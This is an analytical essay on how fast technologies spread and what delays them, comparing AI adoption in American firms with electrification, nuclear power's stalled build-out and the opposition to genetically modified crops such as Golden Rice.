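David's comparison of computers with electric drive gives another reason to be cautious about claims that adoption is accelerating. Computers took 18 years to rise from about 0.5% to 38% of equipment services, while electric drive took 25 years to make the same rise in its share of factory power. David thought this comparison misleading because the computer figures include improvements in quality and the electrical ones don't. When he counted only the motors that drove tools and machinery on the factory floor, their share had grown by 26.2% a year, compared with 26.4% for computers. A technology can therefore reach a country sooner than earlier ones did and still take as long to spread through its economy.

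The 45-year average is also too long to serve as a baseline for delay without opposition, because it includes poor countries and delays from anything that makes adoption expensive, including bad policy. For a rich country and a recent invention, Comin and Hobijn's results suggest a lag of perhaps 5 to 15 years.

The method would be hard to apply to software. None of the 15 technologies is a program; the nearest are counts of personal computers and internet users. The model assumes that every improvement comes with new equipment that somebody must pay to introduce, but a firm can get a better language model overnight on computers it already owns. Comin and Hobijn also required more than ten years of data, and chatbots have been in wide use only since late 2022. Above all, the lag measures when a technology arrives, not how heavily people use it. Two countries can adopt a technology in the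 same year and end up using very different amounts of it, so *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) extends the model to estimate intensity of use separately, for 25 technologies in 139 countries.

### How far AI has got in American firms

The gaps between access to AI, use of it and reorganisation around it are even wider than they were with electricity. Access is nearly universal in rich countries, since anyone with a web browser can open a chatbot. Use has to be measured by survey, and small changes in the wording of the questions make a large difference to the results.

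The US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a panel of 1.2 million. Until November 2025 it asked whether they used AI in producing goods or services. It then asked whether they used AI in any business function, which added tasks such as marketing and administration. The measured share of businesses using AI rose from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the jump to the new wording rather than a surge in use, so the figures from before and after the change do not form a single trend.

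On the new wording, the share of American businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. At that pace, the share would reach half by autumn 2029. If it instead followed an S-shaped curve through the same two points, it would reach half around the end of 2028. Electricity took about ten years to go from a quarter of factory power to half.

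However, this comparison overstates AI adoption relative to electrification, because the two measures differ. The Census Bureau counts a firm as using AI even if one person has only asked a chatbot to draft an advertisement. The equivalent for electricity would be to count every factory with at least one electric fan, but Devine's figures measure electricity's share of all the power driving machines.

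Counting firms also gives a two-person shop the same weight as a large employer. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper covering November 2025 to January 2026, puts use at 18% of firms but 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Simon Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) charts the results published on 22 October. Averaged over six surveys, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. The post updates a chart from September 2025 that had appeared to show AI use falling among large companies, which is a reason not to read much into a few months of data.

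So far firms have adopted AI roughly when they expected to. About 9% said at the start of 2025 that they planned to use it within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) notes that actual use at the end of June was in line with this. In the working paper's survey, the share of firms expected to use AI within six months was 22%, and the actual share had passed that by early October. There is little sign here that large numbers of firms are trying to start using AI and being held up.

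Reorganisation is much further behind. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small businesses that had been through its training programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, up from 56% two years earlier, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Among the users, 84% said AI had not changed the size of their workforce. These firms are unusually keen on AI, with a rate of use higher than the Census figures, and they decided for themselves what counted as full integration. The share among all American small businesses is therefore probably well below 15%.

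Businesses show signs of moving from the easiest uses of AI towards ones closer to the centre of their work, as owners of electric motors did. The share of surveyed users who applied AI to financial analysis and planning rose from 18% to 42% in two years, while the share using it to write marketing copy fell. On David's algebra, though, the largest productivity gains would come only after half of producers had made the change that saves money. If that change is reorganisation, the Census projections of 2028 or 2029 are too early.

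### Does AI need the same rebuilding?

Firms adopting AI avoid the largest expense of electrification, because they don't have to scrap machinery or put up a new building. Computers didn't require new buildings either, yet their benefits took about a quarter of a century to appear in the statistics. Part of that delay came from having to buy the computers, which firms adopting AI can mostly avoid. The rest came from changing who did what and which records went where. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot but leaves their duties unchanged has made much the same choice as the mill at Taftville.

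New firms may avoid the delay of reorganising. Some of the first factories to get the full benefit of electricity were designed around it, and starting a company that works with AI from its first day costs far less than building a factory did. The speed of reorganisation could then depend less on how quickly old firms change than on how quickly new ones take their customers. That would be quick in software but slow in industries where a new firm needs a fleet of aircraft or a hospital.

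The claim that AI can manage its own adoption is harder to test, because it is mostly about systems better than today's. If current AI were already doing much of the work of adoption, small firms without technical staff should be among the main beneficiaries. Instead, large firms are well ahead in using AI, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that use increased between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 77% of the businesses said they would benefit from more training and resources. This is weak evidence, because small firms may have less for AI to do, but it suggests that in 2026 businesses still needed people to show them how to use AI.

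Health care is a partial exception to Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are serious. Kent Applied finds that 27.6% of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI by early October 2026, more than the average for all businesses. But the Census question covers any business function, so a clinic that uses AI only to write letters counts as a user.

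## Nuclear power

Unlike electric motors and computers, nuclear power met organised opposition, and it is the most commonly cited example of a technology stopped by a backlash. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which Klee uses as a precedent for AI. After the accident, the United States approved no new reactor construction until 2012.

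### From 42 orders a year to none

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran American nuclear policy, forecast that the country would have 825 to 1,500 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity by 2000. A large reactor supplies about 1 GW. Actual capacity in 2000 was 98 GW, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

Most of the unbuilt reactors in the Commission's forecast were never planned. Global Energy Monitor's *U.S. nuclear power cancellations outpace existing and future capacity* (2023) counts 172 GW of cancelled American plans and 130 GW of plants that are operating, retired or still in prospect. Together these come to 302 GW, little more than a third of the Commission's lowest figure. Opposition may have deterred some proposals, but the forecast is a poor baseline for measuring what opponents delayed.

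The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* gives a better record, of what utilities ordered, cancelled and had available to run:

| Year | Orders | Cancellations | Operable reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 29 | 0 | 15 |
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 20 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 27 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 67 |
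| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 71 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 78 |

Utilities cancelled 53 reactors before 1979 and another 54 from 1979 to 1983. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of all American cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident. Koomey adds in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Many of the cancelled reactors were still only plans. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission list of 55 cancellations between fiscal year 1975 and the end of 1981 includes 40 reactors still waiting for a construction permit.

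At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, a reactor lost its cooling water on 28 March 1979 and part of its core melted. Nobody died, but Klee recounts that 65,000 people demonstrated against nuclear power in Washington that May, and 200,000 in New York in September. Just before the accident, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy 1945 1985*, 53% of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants and 29% were opposed. Afterwards, opponents became a majority for the first time. Much worse accidents followed at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in April 1986 and at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011.

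Orders for reactors collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident can't have caused the collapse. Public backlash could still have been a cause, because the movement against nuclear power was also older than the accident. In 1971, for example, campaigners against the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a court case that forced regulators to review the environmental impact of every new reactor.

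### How a change of rules lengthens a project

Regulators kept discovering dangers that earlier designs had ignored. Reactor designers did not account for earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant at Bodega Bay, near the San Andreas fault in California. The Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) reports that the number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied new rules to plants already half built.

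When a new rule applies to a plant already under construction, engineers redesign the part it covers, and crews take out finished work that no longer complies. Because pipes, cables and beams share the same space, one change often forces several others. Meanwhile, the crews due to work there next have to wait, and equipment arrives in the wrong order. According to a 1980 study, workers on nuclear sites lost 11 hours a week to missing materials and tools, 8 hours to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and nearly 6 hours to redoing work.

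Paperwork also made small problems slow to fix. At Diablo Canyon in California, if two components were in each other's way, an engineer had to evaluate the conflict and approve a new drawing before anyone could move them. This took days or weeks, and it happened thousands of times. The industry also contributed to the delays. Koomey notes that builders started many reactors with as little as 10% of the design complete, so they would have had to make many changes under any regulator.

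Delay adds to a plant's cost even when nobody is working on it, because interest accrues on the money the utility has borrowed and spent. At an annual interest rate of r, each dollar spent t years before the plant opens has cost (1 + r)ᵗ dollars by opening day.

In an invented example, a utility plans to spend $600 million at the end of each year for five years, and borrows at 10%. After three years, regulators introduce a new safety rule. The required equipment costs $300 million, and installing it means redoing $300 million of finished work. Redesign halts construction for two years, during which the site still costs $150 million a year to supervise and guard. Work then resumes at $600 million a year and takes three more years.

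| | As planned | With the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Years to build | 5 | 8 |
| Construction spending | $3.0 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Interest | $0.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Total on opening day | $3.7 billion | $5.6 billion |

The equipment adds 10% to the budget, but the reactor opens three years late and costs 53% more. More than half of the extra cost is interest. If the utility borrowed at 20%, roughly the peak of American interest rates around 1980, the same rule would add $3.7 billion instead of $1.9 billion. Strict regulation and high interest rates each increase the cost that the other adds, so any division of the blame between them is partly arbitrary.

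In 2009, seven years after the American company Westinghouse applied for approval of its AP1000 reactor design, regulators made it strengthen the building around the reactor to withstand an aircraft strike. Some observers blame this change for delays at the two American projects that used the design, Vogtle in Georgia and VC Summer in South Carolina. The owners of VC Summer abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The Institute for Progress expected financing to nearly double Vogtle's construction cost of about $8,000 per kilowatt.

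### How much of the rising cost came from regulation

Reactor costs were rising while the public still approved of nuclear power. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* quotes an official report that put the increase at 15 to 20% in the year to March 1968. Wages and materials accounted for about six percentage points of this. The other causes included more expensive loans, longer schedules and changing interpretations of the safety requirements. The Cato Institute reports that costs rose by 190% among the 48 reactors started from 1967 onwards and finished before the Three Mile Island accident.

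Construction times and costs rose much further for reactors that were still being built in 1979. The American Enterprise Institute's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* shows construction times for these reactors reaching 13 to 17 years and costs reaching nearly $11,000 per kilowatt in 2010 prices, compared with roughly $1,000 for reactors of the 1960s. The Three Mile Island accident did not lead to such long construction times and high costs at every unfinished plant, however. St. Lucie-2 in Florida took six years and cost $3,100 per kilowatt.

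Koomey and Nathan Hultman have studied American costs most closely. Their *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005* (2007) calculates what electricity from each of 99 reactors cost as it left the plant. In the later essay on Three Mile Island, they used the same records to examine construction times. The shortest construction time was about five years for reactors begun between 1966 and 1972, rose sharply for those begun in 1973, and peaked for those begun in 1974. Reactors of that age may have been at the stage in 1979 when new rules would disrupt them most, though Koomey and Hultman call this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

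If reactors became more expensive everywhere, the cause could be the technology rather than American politics. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus tested this in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016) by comparing the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. They used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if builders had finished each plant in one night. In a summary under the same title, the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that employed two of the three researchers, calls the United States an outlier. Costs rose more gently in most of the other countries and fell steadily in South Korea.

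Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, in *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*, object that the South Korean figures come from the country's nuclear utility and that nobody independent has audited them. In every other country in the study, they point out, costs rose in the modern era. They also argue that the French figures leave out €10 billion of engineering and labour, and that with interest France really spent €106 billion and not €73 billion. (They complained as well that the data were unpublished, but the Breakthrough Institute now offers them for download.)

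These are serious objections to the claim that reactors have no built-in tendency to become more expensive. They are weaker as a defense of American regulation, because American costs still rose fastest and a comparison that excludes interest omits much of the cost of delay. Koomey and colleagues themselves agree that Three Mile Island raised costs, partly by lengthening construction.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) comes closest to separating the causes of rising costs. It divides the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant into 61 parts and compares 1976 with 1987, a period in which the reactor itself stayed the same. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72% of the increase.

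They then modelled in detail the airtight steel and concrete containment building around the reactor. They calculated how much thicker walls, higher prices and slower work each changed its cost, and traced each change to a cause using patents, journal papers and surveys of workers. Between 1976 and 2017 the cost more than doubled. About 30% of the increase came from safety inspections and procedures that interfered with work on site, about 40% from productivity lost to other causes, such as low morale and missing tools, and the remaining 30% from redesign. Between 1976 and 1987 the amount of steel a worker installed per hour fell by 40% and the amount of concrete by 50%, with a steep drop in the year after Three Mile Island. The decline across the whole construction industry was about 14%.

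The Institute for Progress cites the 30% as regulation's share of the rise in plant costs between 1976 and 1988, but the figure covers one building over 41 years, and that building's direct cost is only 3 to 4% of the plant's. The 30% is also a minimum, because safety rules led to some of the redesign and perhaps some of the low morale. The largest wave of regulation came earlier. According to a 1980 study that the institute cites, new rules raised the cost of a plant by 176% between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s, mostly before the period that Eash-Gates and colleagues cover. Regulation could therefore account for much of the early cost increase and a smaller part of the later one.

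### Weak demand, high interest rates and other fuels

American electricity consumption grew by 7% a year from about 1960 until the early 1970s, and utilities ordered reactors expecting that growth to continue. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to around 3%. Between 1973 and 2000, demand would have multiplied about sixfold at 7% a year but only a little more than doubled at 3%. If the Atomic Energy Commission assumed the faster rate, slower growth alone would cut its forecast to between 300 and 540 GW. That is still three to five times the nuclear capacity the country had in 2000, so weak demand can't fully explain the shortfall either.

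Utilities soon had too many power stations of every kind. Koomey notes that they normally aimed for 15 to 20% more capacity than peak demand. The surplus reached 35% in 1975 and stayed between 30 and 41% until 1984. By September 1974, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities had deferred 70 reactors because demand was weak and capital was hard to raise. Interest rates later rose to about 20%, which hurt reactors more than other plants because construction accounts for 60 to 80% of the cost of their electricity. For natural gas plants, up to 70% of the cost is fuel, which the owner buys as the plant runs.

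Gas plants also take only about two years to build, so a utility can wait to start one until it is sure of the demand. A 1978 law opened American power generation to independent companies, whose investors had to cover cost overruns themselves. Output from these companies and other non-utility producers rose from 71 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979 to nearly 400 billion in 1995. In recent decades, cheap gas and renewable power have made it hard even for some existing reactors to stay open.

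Coal plants offer a rough test of these explanations because they faced the same weak demand and interest rates. Between 1972 and 1983, utilities cancelled many coal plants, but more than twice as many reactors. Part of the difference is that reactors take longer to build and need more capital. Opposition probably explains some of the rest. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that reactors cost more to build in states with stronger environmental politics, but coal plants did not. This suggests that opposition mattered, because builders of both kinds of plant in the same state paid similar wages and borrowed in the same market.

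Weak demand and expensive loans would probably have ended the ordering boom of the early 1970s even if nobody had objected to nuclear power. Opposition and regulation seem to have mattered more for the plants that utilities kept building. According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, American reactors of the late 1970s routinely took 150 to 200 months, while France built its standard series in 65 to 90. The difference of seven to nine years per reactor is a high estimate of the delay from regulation and opposition together, since some American utilities with surplus capacity slowed construction on purpose.

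### After Chernobyl

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in a preliminary draft, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, argue that Chernobyl was the accident that changed the course of the industry. They compared growth in the number of operating reactors in 34 countries before and after 1986. The average country added between 0.3 and 0.7 fewer reactors a year afterwards. The fall was larger in democracies, between 0.7 and 1.2 a year.

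They also examined how opponents of nuclear power used the Chernobyl accident. In the US Congress, donations from fossil fuel companies were not associated with votes against nuclear power before the accident. Afterwards, members who had received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often, particularly on close votes. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to make speeches against nuclear power. They were no more likely than others to speak about other public safety issues, so a general concern for safety is a weak explanation for the change.

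The evidence about lobbying is more convincing than the estimate of lost reactors. Utilities had ordered most of the reactors that opened in the late 1980s at least a decade earlier. No American utility had placed an order since 1978, so the number of American reactors was going to stop growing around 1990 with or without the Chernobyl accident. It rose for four years after the accident, to a peak of 112. The United States had 90 of the 294 reactors in democracies in 1985, so it has a large influence on the result. An earlier version, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), attributes the slowdown in democracies to longer construction, which would reduce the number of operating reactors sooner than a lack of orders would. But a comparison of the years before and after 1986 also reflects every other change between the two periods, such as changes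 in fuel prices.

Nuclear power may also have been running out of countries likely to adopt it. IIIEE, an institute at Lund University in Sweden, summarises a study of when the 70 largest countries connected their first commercial reactor. The study found that nearly every rich or large country with fast-growing electricity demand did so from the 1960s to the 1980s, except those with very large fossil fuel reserves. By the 1990s, few countries fitting this description still lacked a reactor.

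### Countries that kept building and one that stopped

Germany provides the strongest evidence that public reaction can stop a technology. After Fukushima, the government closed half of the country's reactors, and the last three shut in April 2023. These plants were already built and working, so construction costs and interest rates cannot explain the decision. Power companies burned more fossil fuel instead. Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate that the closures after Fukushima cost German society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, largely through air pollution.

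France kept building its standard reactors through the early 1980s, after Three Mile Island. The reactors' costs rose only modestly within a series and more when builders moved to a new design. In South Korea, a single company designs, builds, owns and runs all the reactors, so it can apply what it learns at one site to the next. China has recently built reactors in four to six years for about $2 billion each, though Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that few cost figures for East Asia have been independently checked.

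In a 2017 Chinese government survey, only 40% of respondents supported nuclear power, and for a time after late 2016 the industry broke ground on no new plants. The countries that built quickly differed from the United States more in what objectors could do after construction started than in public opinion of reactors. Makarin and colleagues describe how citizens and regulators in democracies can reopen questions after a plant has been approved. This explanation is incomplete, because France is also a democracy. Its advantages probably owed as much to repeating one design as to any limits on objectors.

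At Flamanville in France, regulators changed the requirements while manufacturers were making the large components of a new type of reactor. Companies and inspectors then had to agree on what the new requirements meant, which added years to construction.

### How far AI resembles nuclear power

People fear nuclear power and AI because of rare disasters that they cannot judge from everyday experience. An accident can therefore change opinion even if it harms nobody, as Three Mile Island did. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), after Chernobyl the public associated nuclear accidents with corruption, secrecy and decisions made by too few people. Critics could describe AI developers in similar terms after an accident. Groups with money at stake, including professions that expect to lose work to AI, would also have a reason to keep the accident in the news, as the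 fossil fuel industry had after Chernobyl.

The mechanism that made reactors so expensive should be much weaker for AI. A developer trains a model in months, so a new rule can interrupt only a small unfinished investment, and little interest accrues before the model earns money. If the finished model breaks a rule, the developer can often fix the problem without physical reconstruction, by training the model further or restricting what users can do with it.

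Nuclear power also differs from AI in that American reactors became more expensive to build, while the price of computation has fallen for decades. Eash-Gates and colleagues calculate that the cost of American reactors more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, so new safety requirements added to costs that were already rising. At recent rates of progress, rules that doubled the cost of training an AI model would delay developers by a few months, whereas a doubling of construction costs could make a reactor not worth finishing.

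Electricity from coal is identical to electricity from uranium, so a country could close its reactors without its citizens noticing any difference in their electricity. AI has no equally close substitute. Human workers can do most of the same tasks, but they are slower and more expensive, and the gap will widen if AI improves as forecasters expect. Governments that keep AI out of an occupation would lose more than Germany did by closing its reactors, but the loss would be easy to overlook because people would keep doing the work as they do now.

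### Slow recovery after a change of policy

American policy has turned in favour of nuclear power since 2024, partly because data centres need so much electricity. In July 2024 the ADVANCE Act required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to make licensing more efficient. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and set a target of ten large reactors under construction by 2030. Approval had previously taken six or seven years, so the deadline could shorten it by about five.

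An order cannot speed up construction. If a utility had applied on the day of the order and then built as fast as France did around 1980, its reactor would open between 2032 and 2034. American builders are unlikely to match that pace. The two new reactors at Vogtle took more than 14 years, and the second began commercial operation only in April 2024. One cause was a contractor unprepared for the difficulty of nuclear work, and misplaced steel reinforcement alone caused a six-month delay. After decades of very little demand, few American companies still make parts to the nuclear standard, and those that do can charge high prices.

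Reopening an old reactor is quicker. The accident at Three Mile Island did not damage the site's other reactor, which ran until 2019, when its owner closed it because it was losing money. In September 2024 the owner announced that it would restart the reactor and sell the electricity to Microsoft. It expected even the restart to take until 2028.

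## Genetically modified crops

Reactors are so slow and expensive to build that high interest rates and weak demand can hide the effect of opposition. Genetically modified (GM) crops, plants into which scientists have inserted new genes, avoid much of that problem because farmers can sow the seed with equipment they already own, and companies offered similar seed to countries that then reacted very differently.

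Most GM crops are herbicide-tolerant, insect-resistant, or both. Herbicide-tolerant plants survive a weedkiller that the farmer sprays over the whole field. Insect-resistant plants, known as Bt plants, carry a gene from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*, and make a protein that kills certain insects.

### Rapid adoption in the United States

American farmers could first buy GM seed for major crops in 1996. Herbicide-tolerant soybeans covered 7% of the country's soybean land that year, 68% in 2001 and 94% in 2014, according to the US Department of Agriculture Economic Research Service's *Genetically engineered soybean, cotton, and corn seeds have become widely adopted*. Herbicide-tolerant cotton rose from 10% of cotton land in 1997 to 56% in 2001, according to *Adoption of GE Corn, Cotton, and Soybeans in the U.S* (2019) by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes GM crops. GM maize spread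 more slowly. The Economic Research Service's *Adoption of genetically engineered corn in the United States, by trait, 2000–24* shows that all GM varieties together covered 25% of maize land in 2000, 26% in 2001, 34% in 2002 and 40% in 2003. GM varieties now cover more than 90% of the land under each of the three crops.

Farmers decided whether to plant genetically modified crops, and they gained directly from easier weed control and fewer insects. Shoppers had little reason to notice, because most American maize and soybeans become animal feed, fuel or processed ingredients.

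### The European moratorium

In 1998 the European Union approved MON 810, a Bt maize, for cultivation, but it then approved no new GM plant until May 2004. Governments created this de facto moratorium without a law, by no longer voting for approvals. In June 1999 five of them, including France and Italy, declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain.

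In 2003, the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization about the EU's moratorium on approving GM products. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" in the EU's approval procedures. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether the EU could require approval before sale. By then the EU had begun approving GM products again, mostly for import as food and animal feed.

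The ruling did very little to increase cultivation. European farmers have since grown only one other approved GM crop, a potato bred for industrial starch, which its developer, BASF, withdrew in 2012 after two seasons. MON 810 is still grown, mainly in Spain, but it has never covered more than about 2% of the EU's maize land. The moratorium lasted less than six years, but the delay in planting has lasted 28 years so far. Some of the shortfall in planting would exist even without opposition, because the insect that MON 810 kills is a serious pest in only some parts of Europe.

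### How opposition reached the farm

The mad cow crisis helped the campaign against GM food. In 1996, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, the British government admitted that the disease had probably infected humans, and many Europeans stopped trusting official assurances about food. That year two British supermarket chains began selling GM tomato purée. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and it sold well. By 1999 the campaign had made retailers afraid of losing customers, so they withdrew the purée and removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products. This cost them little, because they could easily buy unmodified tomatoes. Once the large chains refused GM ingredients, farmers had little reason to grow GM crops for people to eat, even where it was legal.

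Compulsory labels strengthened the effect. They let cautious shoppers avoid a product and campaigners find the shops that stock it, and most European manufacturers changed their recipes to avoid labelling their products. Congress did not require labels until 2016, twenty years after American farmers began planting the crops, and the USDA's rules exempted highly refined ingredients such as maize and soy oil. The Center for Food Safety, a campaign group that sued over the rules, says in a press release, *Federal Court Sides with the Public's Right to Know* (2026), that such foods account for about 70% of GM ingredients. In August 2026 a federal court ordered that the exemption end by January 2028. American farmers have already converted nearly all their land, so the labels can now do little to delay adoption.

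In 2015 the EU let member states ban cultivation of crops it had approved, without having to show that the crops were dangerous. Seventeen countries and four regions promptly did so. A seed company that has paid for a full European application can therefore still find most of the market closed.

European caution also spread through trade. A country that exports food to Europe can lose sales of its non-GM harvest if buyers find GM grain mixed into it. In 2002 Zambia refused GM maize that donors had sent during a food shortage, citing health fears and the danger to its exports. Several of its neighbours accepted the maize only after milling, so that nobody could plant it. Thailand, a major rice exporter, kept GM rice out of its fields for similar reasons. Even in the United States, Monsanto shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat in 2004, largely because foreign buyers threatened to buy elsewhere.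 In these cases adopting the technology put exports at risk, whereas Barnett's critics expected competition to hurt countries that hold a technology back.

Delays in approving GM crops can be costly for poorer countries. *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* estimates that a one-year delay in approving a GM cooking banana costs Ugandan consumers about $35 million, and that the same delay for a GM cowpea costs Nigerian consumers about $19 million. These estimates assume that farmers could have started planting immediately.

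### Golden Rice

The longest dispute concerns Golden Rice, a crop intended to prevent blindness. The human body makes vitamin A from beta-carotene, which rice plants produce in their leaves but not in the grain. Golden Rice has two added genes that restart production in the grain and turn it yellow. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, report that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, more than half of whom die within a year of losing their sight. Researchers had a prototype in 1999 and expected the first commercial varieties by 2002.

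Breeding and field trials of Golden Rice took far longer. Protesters uprooted a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013. In December 2015 the country's Supreme Court stopped the testing, planting and import of GM products, but it reversed its decision eight months later, according to ISAAA's *USDA GAIN Releases Philippine Biotechnology Update* (2016). In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to permit commercial growing of Golden Rice.

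Fourteen opponents, including Greenpeace, challenged the permit, and on 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked it and also blocked a Bt eggplant. TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears* reports that the court considered the threat to people and the environment potentially grave because scientists disagreed about the risks, and halted planting until government agencies submitted proof of safety. Regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already assessed the rice favourably as food. The court objected to the lack of "full scientific certainty", a standard that no new crop could meet if judges applied it literally.

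The ruling was still in force in December 2025, while the Supreme Court reviewed it, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). The court does not appear to have decided since. Government projects to help farmers adopt the two crops have also stopped, and Bohol, Mindoro, Benguet and Negros Occidental have their own bans on growing GM crops.

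Philippine regulators have nevertheless continued to approve other crops. In August 2024 the Court of Appeals narrowed its ban to Golden Rice and the eggplant, according to the Inquirer, a Manila newspaper. In April 2026 regulators approved a different GM rice, with extra iron and zinc, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). By June a farmers' network that had helped bring the Golden Rice case was demanding the suspension of the new rice too.

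### An estimate of what the delay cost

Wesseler and Zilberman tried to measure the power of the opposition to Golden Rice in India, which has never approved the crop. They estimated the health benefits at $2.78 billion in present value, against costs of $16 million for publicity and $4 million for continued breeding. A government weighing only these costs and benefits would have approved the rice at once. They inferred that the government perceived some further cost, such as environmental harm or lost votes, and calculated how large that cost had to be.

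In their model the government has two choices. It can approve the rice immediately and gain N − G, where N is the net benefit and G the perceived cost. Or it can wait to learn whether the fear behind G is justified. With probability q the fear proves groundless and the government approves the rice then; otherwise it never does. If the answer arrives at an average rate of h per year, and the government discounts future benefits at a rate μ, waiting is worth qNh ÷ (μ + h). Waiting is therefore the better choice when

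G > N × (μ + (1 − q)h) ÷ (μ + h)

Wesseler and Zilberman assumed an average wait of ten years (h = 0.1), a 50% chance that the fear is groundless, and a discount rate of about 3%. Under these assumptions, the perceived cost has to exceed $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year for ten years.

The result is the smallest fear that would make the delay rational for a government that reasons as the model assumes, not a measure of opponents' influence. It depends heavily on q, which nobody has measured. The threshold falls to $0.6 billion if the government is almost sure that the fear is groundless, and rises to nearly $2.8 billion if it is almost sure that the fear is justified.

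When a government expects an answer soon, it loses little by waiting, so even a modest fear is enough to justify postponing approval. Opponents therefore gain most by raising new concerns just before a decision, which Wesseler and Zilberman think happens regularly with GM crops.

Their estimate of the harm to health does not depend on q. Postponing a whole programme by *a* years reduces its present value by a fraction 1 − e^(−μa), or about 26% for ten years. They applied this to the 5.57 million years of healthy life that Golden Rice would have saved, and found a loss of 1.42 million years. Without discounting, the loss is about 2 million years, or 204,000 for each year of delay.

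Several of their assumptions are cautious. They valued a year of healthy life at only $500 and assumed that Golden Rice would save 204,000 such years annually, about 9% of those India loses to vitamin A deficiency. In a more optimistic scenario, the perceived cost would have to exceed $11.6 billion. Their most important assumption, though, is that India could have introduced Golden Rice in 2002.

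### Was the rice ready?

Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming in developing countries, think that Golden Rice was not ready. In *Disembedding grain*, they say the main obstacle was breeding the new trait into varieties that grow well in the Philippines. The beta-carotene strains kept yielding less than ordinary rice. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *Anti-GMO activists can't be blamed for Golden Rice's unfulfilled promise* (2016), Stone says that the rice had simply not succeeded in the breeding institutes' test plots. He also noted that year that nobody had yet submitted it to the Philippine regulator, in remarks reproduced by GMWatch, a campaign site opposed to GM crops.

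Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) reply in *Golden Rice* that regulation caused much of the breeding trouble. Regulators approve an "event", which is one particular insertion of the genes into the plant's DNA. Because each approval is expensive, developers chose one event and crossed it into each local variety over many generations. They could have inserted the genes into a range of varieties at once and kept whichever grew best, but they would have had to pay for many more approvals.

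This reply is convincing about the mechanism but doesn't estimate the delay in years. In the Philippines, at least 16 years passed between the prototype and any application. Some of that time went to ordinary plant breeding and some to breeding slowed by the rules, and nobody has shown how to separate the two. Regulators then took at most about five years to issue the permit. The court's ban, which has lasted more than two and a half years so far, is the only part of the delay that opponents clearly caused.

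The starting date of 2002 also looks too early. At a 2026 workshop for Philippine judges that ISAAA helped to organise, a former dean of public health said that the safety assessment of a GM crop takes 10 to 14 years. If we count from 1999, Golden Rice would have been ready between 2009 and 2013, which makes the 2021 permit eight to twelve years late instead of nineteen. Even this may overstate the delay, since a new crop can fail for reasons unrelated to regulators.

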